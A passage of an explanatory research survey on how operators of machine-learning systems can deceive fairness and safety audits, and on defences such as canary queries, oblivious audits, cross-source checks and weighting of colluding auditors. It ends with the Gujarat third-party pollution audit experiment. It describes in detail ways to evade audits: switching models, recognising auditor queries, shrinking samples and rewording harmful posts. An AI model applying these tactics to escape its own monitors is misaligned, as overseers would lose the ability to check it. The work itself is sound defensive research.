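Suppose the hiring tool assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women and recommends 600 of the men and 450 of the women. N is then the 400 rejected men plus the 450 accepted women, or 850. If the auditor uses all 200 queries on those 850 people, the operator can still widen the gap between the two recommendation rates by up to 0.65. If the auditor picks the 200 queries at random, the operator can widen it by up to about 0.77.

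Few employers would want a gap that large, so the bound describes what remains possible despite an audit, not what an operator would do. It also assumes that the operator's model can fit any pattern. When Verma and colleagues simulated the switch with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap always widened by less than the bound. Larger audits reduced the manipulation but did not eliminate it.

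### Knowledge the operator does not have

If the operator lies during the audit, holding it to its answers is useless. The auditor needs some idea of what truthful answers would look like. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, call this the auditor's prior, the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to find. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether a model in this set could have produced them, and treats fair answers that fail the second check as a sign of manipulation.

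The researchers prove in two lines that the check fails if the operator knows what the auditor expects. At least one of the expected models must be fair, because otherwise the auditor could have declared the operator unfair without an audit. The operator can find that model, copy its answers, and always look both fair and honest. Auditors are open to this if they rely on a public dataset or, as in Yan and Zhang's method, on the operator's own description of its model family.

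A private dataset with known correct answers restores some of the auditor's power. For a content moderation system, it might contain posts that the system should clearly allow. The auditor rejects any set of answers with too many errors on this dataset. Each changed answer may add an error, so a cheating operator changes as few as it can.

The chance of detection depends on how unequal the correct answers are between groups, relative to the error the auditor tolerates. Detection is certain if they are so unequal that even the most accurate fair answers reach the limit on errors. If the correct answers are equal, the chance is zero, because making the operator's answers fairer cannot take them further from the correct ones. This is a problem for hiring audits, because an auditor whose records show equally capable men and women would find the doctored answers at least as accurate as the operator's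 original ones.

To measure how much an operator could hide, the researchers trained models on two kinds of data. On census data from Minnesota, the models predicted whether a person had a job, and the audit compared white people with everyone else. On photographs of celebrities, the models predicted attributes such as smiling, and the audit compared men with women. The simulated operators cheated using four published methods for repairing unfair models. These methods make a model fair while losing as little accuracy as possible, which is also the best way to produce false answers that look genuine. An operator who can cheat this way could therefore use the same software to repair its real model, but its users would then get less accurate decisions.

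The operators could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, and nearly all the methods could conceal the original unfairness completely. The researchers then set the auditor's error limit using the best accuracy that any model had achieved on the task, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. On the smiling task, the gap an operator could hide undetected shrank to zero. In the other three settings, operators could still hide some gap even in the largest audits.

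Smiling is easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. On harder tasks, doctored answers are difficult to distinguish from honest mistakes. Predicting who will do well in a job is much harder than spotting a smile, so an auditor of hiring tools will probably face this difficulty.

### Canary queries

A canary query is a test query whose true answer the auditor already knows. For a hiring tool, the auditor could submit an application through an ordinary customer account, note the answer, and later include the same application in the official audit. If the two answers differ, the vendor has probably altered one.

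Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, work out how often this succeeds. They begin with the number of answers that the operator has to change. Changing one answer moves that group's pass rate by 1 divided by the size of the group, so changes in the smaller group have the most effect:

changes needed ≥ (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

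In the audit of 200 men and 200 women, hiding the excess of 0.05 takes 0.05 × 200 = 10 changes. If the operator changes m of n answers, and the auditor has included k canaries that each have a probability q of going unrecognised, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

With 20 canaries that the operator cannot recognise (q = 1), this is 1 − (1 − 10/400)^20, or about 40%. If the operator recognises one canary in five, it falls to 33%. The auditor would need 119 canaries that the operator cannot recognise, about 30% of the audit, to reach 95%.

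A 40% chance of detection may be enough, since checking every time deterred the operator in the inspection game once that chance exceeded 20%. But if the auditor's sample contains 360 men and only 40 women, two changed answers hide the same excess of 0.05, and 20 canaries catch them less than 10% of the time. The operator would then cheat even if it were checked every time. Balancing the groups takes the auditor little effort, and in this example it determines whether checks can deter the operator.

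Godinot and colleagues suggest that an auditor could also ask crowd workers to label the canaries. This is riskier, because the workers supply the right answer, which may differ from the answer the tool gives its users. An honest operator whose tool made a mistake would then appear to be cheating.

### Hiding the questions

The vendor in the example needs only ten changes because it knows which 400 applications count. An operator can tailor its response to any queries it can see, as Meta reportedly did with Japanese regulators' searches of its advertising archive. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose an oblivious audit, in which the operator never learns which answers the auditor has read.

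The auditor and operator first agree on a large set of candidate applications, for example 2,000. The operator records a decision on each one, then sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which commits it to those decisions without revealing them. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and looks up their decisions by private information retrieval, a technique for reading a database entry without showing the owner which entry was read.

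For each lookup, the auditor in effect sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The operator multiplies its table of decisions by this list, which it cannot read, and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can decrypt. The auditor sees only 400 answers, so the operator reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit.

Suppose the candidate set contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the true gap is again 0.15. Reducing it to 0.10 now takes 50 changes instead of 10, but that is still 2.5% of the set, so the larger number alone does not make canaries more effective. They become more effective because the operator does not know which candidates will be sampled. If the gap in the candidate set is exactly 0.10, a random sample of 400 will show a larger gap about half the time. To pass reliably, the operator must make more changes than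 it otherwise would, and each extra change might hit a canary.

| Audit and response | Answers changed | Chance of failing the fairness test | Chance that 20 perfect canaries catch the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator knows the 400 queries and cuts the gap to 0.10 | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | None | 40% |
| Oblivious audit, gap cut to 0.10 | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) | About 50% | 40% |
| Oblivious audit, gap removed entirely | 150 of 2,000 (7.5%) | About 2% | 79% |

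The paper's main theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the operator to pass with probability 1 − δ:

changes = (true gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)) × N

Here n is the size of the smaller group in the audit sample, and N is its size in the candidate set. The square root is the operator's safety margin. In the example, a 5% risk of failure requires a margin of 0.21. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.10, so the operator cannot build in the full margin and can at most remove the gap. The formula is conservative, and a standard approximation suggests that about 120 changes would already reduce the risk of failure to 5%.

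Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three real datasets. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit sample, the tolerance was half the true gap, and the canaries had a 0.8 chance of going unrecognised.

| Data and groups compared | Smaller group's share | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, oblivious audit | Detection with 50 canaries, ordinary audit | Detection with 50 canaries, oblivious audit |
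|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 34% | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 40% | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 8% | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

For a given number of canaries, the oblivious audit raises the chance of detection, at most doubling it. It helps least where the true gap and the smaller group are both small, as with the social media posts. The gain is probably overstated. In every case the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the operator in the calculation removes the whole gap in the oblivious audit but only half of it in the ordinary one. An operator willing to accept a slightly higher risk of failure could make fewer changes.

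The computing requirements are low. Looking up one answer took about 1 millisecond in a 128-kibibyte table, which has room for roughly a million yes-or-no decisions, and 3.6 seconds in an 8-gibibyte table. These times exclude the initial setup. The operator also has to decide on every candidate, but it does not have to alter or retrain its model.

The main weakness is that the operator still knows the candidate set and its purpose. It can use a doctored model for all 2,000 applications and its usual model for real applicants, in which case only the canaries can expose the switch. A fair result also means little if the candidates do not resemble real applicants. The auditor could avoid sharing a candidate set by running encrypted queries directly through the model, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too demanding for most purposes because it needs far more computation and often requires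 changes to the model.

### Checking against a second source

Canaries let an auditor check a few of the operator's answers against outside evidence. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues extend this check to a larger sample, comparing answers from the official audit interface with a second source such as the operator's public website. If the two sources should agree exactly, a single mismatch exposes manipulation.

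The audit interface and the public portal usually record different things. A hiring tool's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its portal accepts only a résumé. The auditor could guess gender from the last letters of the first name, a method that was right 94.2% of the time on the French names in the researchers' data. Even with an honest operator, that error rate would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. The auditor therefore alleges manipulation only when the number of mismatches exceeds a limit, set so that an honest operator has at most a 5% risk of being falsely accused.

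The researchers simulated this with American income data and a model that gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the men's rate. The operator could satisfy the four-fifths rule on the audit interface by turning about 32% of the women's unfavourable answers into favourable ones. But the changes that made the model look fair also created mismatches, and an auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for comparisons detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

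The auditor has to estimate the error rate of the matching from independent data, such as a census, because an operator who supplies that figure can exaggerate it and make the effects of cheating look like noise. The auditor is then provably no more likely to accuse a cheating operator than an honest one.

The proof also assumes that the operator cannot recognise the auditor on the public website. Auditors can vary their network addresses and imitate ordinary users, but operators can learn to spot them, and this could easily become an arms race.

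### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

An auditor could instead demand a guarantee that the answers are genuine. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could prove that it trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint, or that a particular model produced particular answers. The operator has to cooperate in running the protocol, which can require a lot of computation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that regulation does not currently support such proofs.

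A proof about one model is of little use if the operator runs another for its users, so the operator would have to keep producing proofs while the system is in service. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2025 protocol of this kind, which certifies fairness on the data the system receives from day to day. Biswas and colleagues point out that the proof shows that a calculation is correct, but not that the auditor fed the model's real answers into it.

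Secure hardware offers a similar guarantee by running the model in a sealed part of a processor, which can confirm what code it ran. The operator must install and use the approved hardware, and the auditor must trust its manufacturer.

Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, see a trade-off in nearly all of these defences. The more an auditor relies on knowledge of a system, the fewer queries it needs, but the more opportunities the operator has to mislead it. They argue that any information the operator discloses for an audit needs checking by outside means, such as legal powers to obtain data from the operator's servers.

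### Who has the advantage

An operator who controls the only source of answers can always deceive the auditor. The auditor can do better only with evidence that the operator cannot see or alter. To accuse an operator, the auditor may have to reveal which canary exposed the deception, and the operator will then recognise that canary next time. The auditor therefore has to keep creating new secrets for later audits, but does not need new methods.

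The operator can innovate by getting better at recognising the auditor's tests, which lowers q in the canary formula. If the vendor in the balanced audit of 400 applications learns to recognise half of the 20 canaries, detection falls from 40% to 22%, and the auditor needs about 40 canaries to restore it. If the vendor learns to recognise three-quarters, the auditor needs about 80. Eventually the auditor must disguise the canaries better, because no number of them helps once q reaches zero. None of the proofs shows how low an operator could push q, or what that would cost.

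Most of the results concern yes-or-no decisions, two groups and a single metric that both sides know in advance. Godinot and colleagues expect their method to work for other metrics and for several groups if the auditor can calculate how far one changed answer moves the result. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write in *Robust ML Auditing* that demographic parity is the easiest fairness metric to manipulate, because it depends only on who receives a favourable decision, not on whether the decision was correct. Auditors who use other metrics may therefore do somewhat better than these figures suggest.

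All of these defences also assume an honest auditor. An auditor colluding with the operator could reveal which queries are canaries or hand over the private dataset. The operator could then look both fair and honest without developing any new evasion technique.

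## Simulations of auditors who collude and operators who adapt

Honest auditors who measure the same system as a dishonest one reduce the damage it does, but only if they can tell whose figures to discount. In October 2026, Biswas and colleagues simulated joint audits in which some auditors secretly act for the operator.

### How two false reporters can swing an audit

Auditors might work together because few organisations have enough realistic test cases. A hospital has patient records and an employer has job applications, but each collection is small, unrepresentative and too sensitive to share. In the simulation, each auditor queries the model with its own cases and shares only four numbers: how many cases it tested from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups' positive-decision rates that a single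 auditor holding all the cases would find. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps would not give this result, because some auditors have very few cases from one group.

One audited system, a language model that flagged toxic comments, flagged 20.8% of comments mentioning Christians and 43.6% of those mentioning Muslims. The gap was 22.8 percentage points, and the tolerance was 5. Twenty honest auditors held all the real comments, including 17,622 about Muslims. Two dishonest auditors joined them, and each claimed to have tested a large batch of comments about Muslims, none of which the model flagged. If the two invented about 12,200 comments in total, the apparent rate for Muslims would fall to 25.8%, low enough for the model to pass. Both reports look possible, because an honest auditor might hold only comments about Muslims, and nobody else sees the comments.

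### Checking auditors against their own records

The researchers' defence, AUDITOPUS, divides the audit into rounds of 300 queries per auditor, which limits how much anyone can add in one round and builds a record for each auditor. An honest auditor draws cases at random from one collection, so its figures vary only by chance. The simulated dishonest auditors begin with neutral figures, then choose whatever counts bring the pooled gap closest to zero, so their reports keep changing.

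Each honest auditor compares every new report with the same auditor's earlier ones. It checks the mix of the two groups and the rate of positive decisions in each, and takes the largest deviation, S, measured in standard deviations and capped at 8. The report then counts with

weight = 1/(1 + S)²

A report one standard deviation from its auditor's past figures gets a weight of 0.25. If a dishonest auditor reports a 50% rate in the first round and then claims 150 positive decisions out of 150, the later report is about 12 standard deviations from the earlier figure and gets the minimum weight of 1/81.

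More familiar defences compare auditors with each other. Taking the median, for example, reduces the influence of extreme figures, including those from honest auditors with unusual cases. The table shows how often an unfair model passed, averaged over audits with 1 to 19 dishonest auditors and 20 honest ones. The second task was guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

| Task and true gap | No defence | Median | AUDITOPUS |
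|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, 0.228 | 95% | 42% | 0% |
| Toxic comments, 0.190 | 99% | 33% | 0% |
| Toxic comments, 0.060 | 97% | 68% | 78% |
| Occupations, 0.272 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Occupations, 0.148 | 97% | 46% | 0% |
| Occupations, 0.063 | 100% | 20% | 9% |

AUDITOPUS cut the average error in the estimated gap by 78% on both tasks compared with no defence, from about 0.16 to 0.03. Even when 19 of the 39 auditors (49%) were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed.

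Unfair models close to the tolerance remain hard to catch. The toxicity model with a gap of 0.060 passed half the time even when every auditor was honest. The defence gives less weight to honest reports that deviate by chance, which shifted the estimate by 0.010 on average, exactly the amount by which the model exceeded the tolerance. Passing a model that narrowly exceeds the tolerance is not a serious error. All six models were unfair, so the experiments do not show how often AUDITOPUS would fail a fair one.

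### Liars who keep their story straight

AUDITOPUS detects liars because they keep adjusting their figures. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade checks of this kind, but argue that such attackers could no longer adapt each round to cancel out the honest reports. Attackers may not need to adapt, because the paper's formula gives an auditor who claims 300 unflagged comments about Muslims in every round a weight of about 0.34 in the second round and 0.67 by the eleventh. Honest reports average only about 0.2, because they vary by chance. The researchers did not test this attack, which looks like an obvious next move for a dishonest auditor. Repeating a sample of each auditor's queries could catch it, but the auditors would then have to share the sensitive records that they pooled counts to protect.

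The simulation also assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate. When several of them push the estimate past zero, each tries to correct the others' overshoot, which makes their reports more erratic. If they agreed on shares in advance, they could all report steady figures. The simulation further assumes that someone vets every auditor's identity, since otherwise the operator could enrol as many false auditors as it liked.

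The auditors' queries must also look like ordinary traffic, but Godinot and colleagues point out that regulatory audits are usually declared or easy to detect. An operator that recognises the queries can falsify its own answers, so it does not need dishonest auditors.

The number of dishonest auditors is fixed in each run, so the simulation cannot show whether dishonesty spreads. *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (2026) simulates taxpayers and inspectors who both change their behaviour, so dishonesty can spread. As evasion grows, corrupt inspectors collect more bribes and do better than honest ones. Evasion later falls when the taxpayers who still comply cluster together.

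### Gaming a schedule of regular reports

An operator that knows how it will be audited can adapt without help from the auditor. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a platform that reports on its own performance every six months for six years. They chose the interval to match the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The platform reports a figure between 0 and 1, and a higher figure looks better. Under the basic schedule, the auditor checks every third report against the true figure and flags it if the difference exceeds

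1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the reported figure and n is the number of cases behind it. At p = 0.5, this limit is 0.031 for 1,000 cases and 0.098 for 100. A platform that exaggerates by 0.05 can therefore escape by basing its report on fewer cases.

| What the platform does | Audits on published dates | Repair and result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.05 to every report | Caught at the first audit | None needed |
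| Reports the highest of five estimates | Usually caught at the first or second audit | None specific to this tactic |
| Reports the figure from a year earlier | Caught late or not at all | None specific to this tactic |
| Adds 0.05 and cuts the sample from 1,000 to 100 | Never caught | Minimum sample of 500: caught at the first audit |
| Adds 0.05 only when no audit is due | Never caught | Secret random dates: caught in all 30 runs, whether it always exaggerates or guesses the dates |

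The minimum sample reduces this gaming but does not end it. With exactly 500 cases the limit is 0.044, so a platform can meet the minimum and still exaggerate by 0.04. The rule also flags honest platforms that have few cases.

Secret audit dates work better, as the inspection game would predict, because the platform has no safe time to exaggerate. But the platform can still use any trick that survives an audit, such as the smaller sample. Burnat and Davidson also tested an auditor who checks every later report after seeing a suspicious difference. This auditor never saw one when the platform exaggerated only between published audit dates. When the platform used the small-sample trick, the auditor went from two audits to eight but flagged no reports, because each difference was within the limit.

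The simulated platform cannot learn and faces no penalty, so it keeps exaggerating after it is caught. Burnat and Davidson picked figures that would make the tricks work, such as the exaggeration of 0.05. Their results show which audits have which loopholes, but not whether a real platform would find them worth using.

### Swapping harmful posts for harmful posts that score better

Secret audit dates don't help if the measurement itself is misleading. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, also by Burnat and Davidson, a detector gives each post a harm score from 0 to 1. The platform passes if the posts it recommends average no more than 0.20, and it chooses the most engaging mix that passes. In the paper's example, one harmful post scores 0.95, but a rewording that does the same harm scores 0.15, so the platform can pass while recommending only the reworded post.

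Their repair, the "semantic envelope", requires the auditor to publish groups of equivalent posts and give every post the highest score in its group. The rewording then also scores 0.95, and the platform gains nothing by switching. For any mix of posts,

harmful share ≤ average score / lowest group score among harmful groups

The lowest such score in the example is 0.85, so a platform that passes can recommend at most 23.5% harmful posts (0.20/0.85). The most engaging mix that passes contains 7.4% harmful posts.

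Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, the harmful share fell from 100% to an average of 11.6%. Giving each post its group's average score instead left the share at 26.6%. The 100% figure is unsurprising because the researchers gave every harmful post a slightly more engaging rewording that scored low. The bound is stronger evidence because they proved it for every mix the platform could choose.

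The repair closes one loophole, but its bound covers only the rewordings the auditor has listed, so a platform can look for new ones or lobby over which posts count as equivalent. It can also look for a kind of harm that the detector misses in every wording. If the highest score among those wordings is 0.05, the formula allows a harmful share of 0.20/0.05 = 4, or 400%, which is no limit. A single labelling mistake can be just as damaging, because the platform can direct all its recommendations to a harmful post that the auditor has labelled harmless. Engagement also fell by about 23% in the random catalogues, which would give platforms a reason to look for these workarounds.

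### Safety work where the auditor is looking

An operator can respond to an audit by doing real safety work, but only on the problems the auditor can see. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this for audits that use differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal very little about any individual. The privacy budget is fixed, so making one statistic more accurate makes others noisier. The auditor divides this budget, and its capacity for follow-up investigations, among several types of harm. The developer sees the allocation and decides where to direct its safety effort.

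Suppose there are three equally common harms, and the auditor considers the first three times as important as each of the others. If the auditor treats them equally, the developer does too, and 84% of each harm remains. If the auditor moves 60% of its follow-up capacity and 80% of the privacy budget to the first harm, the developer also prioritizes that harm, leaving 69% of the first harm and 95% of each of the others. Compared with equal treatment, total harm falls by about 5% when weighted by importance but rises by about 3% when unweighted.

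Burnat and Davidson judge an audit by its "observability gap", which adds up the following for each harm:

importance × (1 − follow-up share × accuracy) × remaining harm

The observability gap falls by 17% in the example, partly because the auditor can now see more of the most important harm, so harm itself may not have fallen by the same proportion.

The proposed fix, Strategic Private Audit Design (SPAD), adjusts the allocation step by step and recalculates the developer's best response each time. Compared with treating all harms equally, it reduced the gap by 5–14% when all harms were equally important and by 20–44% when they were not. Part of the improvement in the unequal case comes from concentrating on important harms. SPAD did 13–20% better than an auditor that divided its resources in proportion to importance but ignored the developer's response. With the smallest privacy budget,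 all methods performed about equally well.

Under SPAD, the developer still follows the auditor's attention, but its neglect shifts towards harms that the auditor considers less important. People affected by those harms may end up worse off. The auditor also needs to know the developer's costs, and a regulator or trusted service must control the noise, because a developer who could add extra noise could hide harm without reducing it.

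### Firms that learn from the rules

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) goes further by simulating firms that learn. Each simulated market has 80 firms, which choose among seven strategies ranging from doing more than the rules require to openly breaking them. The firms repeat strategies that have been profitable and copy successful competitors. Under a fixed, machine-readable rule, 86.8% of their choices late in the simulation were what He calls "edge strategies".

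Updating the rule after each rise in harm or borderline behaviour reduced consumer harm by only 4%, and many firms moved to the new boundary. A more elaborate scheme added random variation to the audits and a direct check on consumer harm, without increasing the expected number of audits. It reduced harm by 12%, but edge strategies still made up 80.2% of choices, and the share of firms shifting to loopholes rose from 11.4% to 12.6%. Most of the benefit came from the harm check. Without it, harm returned almost to its level under the fixed rule, whereas removing the random variation made little difference.

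In one version, the regulator also learns. It reduced harm by 9% but changed the rules far more often than the other regulators did. This resembles an arms race, but neither side can invent new methods, as in the economic models. The simulation therefore cannot show whether real firms and regulators would keep inventing methods or run out of affordable ones.

He chose the costs and profits of each strategy instead of estimating them from real firms. The simulation also leaves out courts, lobbying and political delay, any of which could slow or redirect the cycle. He suggests testing whether real firms move closer to a legal threshold after a regulator puts the rule into machine-readable form. Burnat and Davidson likewise say nobody has yet established whether real developers shift their safety work in response to announced audit plans.

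## Experiments and statistical studies of auditors paid by their clients

Economists have measured how much an auditor's report depends on who chooses and pays the auditor in older kinds of auditing, such as pollution checks on factories and emissions tests on cars. Economic models and simulations cannot measure this because their payoffs are invented. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid for a randomly chosen half of a group of factories, and had a second team repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

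### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. 3ie, which funds impact evaluations and supported the experiment, describes the audit system that followed in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court required highly polluting plants to have an outside audit every year, in addition to inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

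The scheme had rules against cheating, but they made little difference. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an auditing firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable, and that the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality. Manufacturers asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator never acted on them. The court refused in 2010 and told the regulator to make sure that the data did not "collect dust in the archives", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

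Taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and plants that disclosed their fees reported an average of about 24,000. At those prices, many auditors must have been skipping measurements and filling in the figures some other way.

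### A reformed audit for half the plants

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to identify the small and medium-sized plants that had to have an audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned half to a reformed audit for 2009 and 2010. After they removed plants that turned out to be ineligible, 473 remained, most of them textile factories. Of these, 233 had the reformed audit and 240 had the ordinary one.

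The reform had four parts. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced repeat measurements, called backchecks, for a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, judged by comparing each auditor's readings with the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

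A 20% rate of backchecks is a serious threat to an auditor who invents readings for several clients. If the auditor invents the readings for ten visits, and each visit has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that at least one is backchecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked a sample of plants with ordinary audits. The auditors there had no warning, and the regulator did not see the results. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

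| Share of readings | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| All pollutants: within the legal limit, according to the backcheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Airborne particles: just below the limit, according to the auditor | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: just below the limit, according to the backcheck | 19% | 14% |

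Auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the ordinary arrangement and by about 5 points under the reform, a fall of roughly 80%.

The readings for airborne particles also give an idea of how the auditors cheated. Nearly three-quarters of the ordinary auditors' readings were just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it. Plants that spent just enough on filters to meet the limit could also produce this pattern, but the backchecks found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. This would happen if some auditors wrote down plausible figures without measuring anything, because some clean plants would then look dirtier than they were.

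Plants may have caused part of the difference between auditors' readings and backchecks by gaming the audits. Auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls or reduce the load on its boiler for the day, and an honest auditor would report the low reading in good faith. Gaming is unlikely to be the main explanation, because it would not put so many readings in the same narrow band. The difference also shrank when the researchers changed the auditors' incentives but kept the advance scheduling. If anything, Duflo and colleagues expected more gaming at the reformed plants, which would make the reform look less effective than it was.

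### The same auditors in both groups

In the first year, 9 of 42 auditing firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, as did 15 of 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare the same firm's readings under each arrangement. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reformed arrangement than when a plant had hired it. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so the reform did not work simply by attracting better auditors.

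This comparison uses only what auditors reported. Adjusting for the backcheck results weakens the evidence, because the researchers had far fewer pairs of readings. Across all firms, the reform removed about 70% of the average understatement of pollution (0.21 of 0.30 standard deviations). Within firms, the estimated reduction was 0.15 standard deviations, but this could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.12). A firm could also employ several teams, so it may have sent different people to the two kinds of plant.

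An auditor's honesty can vary from one client to another. In Gujarat, the same firm could be a poor auditor at one factory and a fairly good one at another in the same season. Bova and colleagues' simulation instead gives each auditor a fixed quality until that auditor imitates a more successful one. A regulator that expelled the worst firms and let plants choose among the rest would probably still get false reports, because the remaining firms would face the same pressure. The regulator could also get better reports without finding unusually principled auditors.

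Duflo and colleagues mention a companion study that found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in this market. Some false reporting continued under the reform. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while backchecks found only 14% there.

Auditors also seem to have adjusted to the chance of being caught. After engineers began to backcheck ordinary plants, audit firms that had recently been backchecked reported more accurately at other ordinary plants. Their reporting did not change at reformed plants, where they had expected backchecks all along. The researchers consider this evidence tentative.

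### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the four parts together because there were too few plants to test each one separately. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the central fund, the backchecks or the accuracy pay.

There is some indirect evidence about the effect of the accuracy pay. When the pay began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to ordinary plants, interrupting a steady decline. But the pay began at every reformed plant at once, so anything else that changed at those plants at the start of the year could explain the jump. The researchers also reallocated auditors at that time, and an auditor new to a plant may notice more.

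The fees alone did not make honesty profitable for the average auditor. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it. In the first year, when the fee was flat, skipping the work saved that full amount. In the second year, an auditor in the most accurate half would have kept 26,500 rupees (52,500 − 26,000), while one who skipped the work and landed in the lowest pay band would have kept 35,000. Auditors probably feared something worse than a smaller fee, such as losing their certificates or their place in the scheme, although the researchers had announced no such penalty. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires that is consistent with this explanation. It found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

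They also argue that each part would be weak alone. If the plant still chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, which would work against the backchecks. If an outside body chose the auditor but plants could still bargain over the fee, the fee could fall below the cost of measuring. If fees rose without backchecks, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. These arguments about incentives are reasonable, but they are not results of the experiment.

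### How the plants responded

More truthful reports led plants to pollute less. In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, plants in the reformed group emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. Air pollution fell only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

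The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and they were also the most likely to be penalized. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore deterred pollution only where a penalty was likely.

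The size of the reduction is uncertain, because a few ordinary plants had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the high readings were genuine, since the same plants had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

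### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leadership approved a permanent reform in 2012, but the regulator also needed the High Court's consent and did not introduce the changes until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so that neither the auditor nor an official can influence the choice. According to J-PAL, plants once again pay their auditors, but the fee is fixed. A notice in Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020) shows that the regulator still planned to allot auditors "through randomization" for 2020–21.

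The 2012 plan included backchecks, in which academics would visit plants to repeat the measurements, but in 2019 3ie found that officials were still only reading the reports. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. Nobody explained why, but 3ie suggests that the regulator may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have had some influence.

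The staffing explanation is plausible. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national government's auditor, describes a regulator with far more work and fewer staff. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, its cumulative number of industrial permits rose from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it analysed rose only from 19,567 to 24,542, so samples per permit fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's posts.

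The same chapter is the best available evidence on the audits after the reform. The national auditor examined the reports on 26 large industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19 and found air pollution readings that did not match those from the regulator's own inspections or, where plants had them, continuous monitors. Only six reports calculated the total amount of air pollution, and five of those got it wrong. In every case, the environmental auditors measured noise only in the daytime, although a different limit applies at night. The public could not see the reports.

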